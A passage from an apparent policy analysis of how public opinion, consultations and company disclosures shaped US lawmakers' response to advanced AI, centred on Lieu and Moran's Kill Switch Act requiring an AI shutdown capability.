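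Constituents probably do more to limit what lawmakers will support than to supply the details of policy. Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favored requiring a shutdown capability, but few people would probably oppose an off switch, and few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top issues. Governments that ask the public directly may not make much use of the answers. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". State legislators in the Twitter study did respond strongly to the public, but posting about an issue is much easier than changing a policy because of a consultation.

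The events themselves best explain the letters, which members wrote in response to the companies' disclosures, within days or weeks of them. They explain legislation less well. Politico reported that the OpenAI hack had spurred lawmakers who were "already on edge", and two other House members had unveiled a very different plan for advanced AI less than two months before Lieu and Moran's. Roll Call noted that Congress still had no consensus on a federal framework. After several more disclosures and months of coverage, the Kill Switch Act still had not passed. On November 26, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the few weeks before the new Congress took office.
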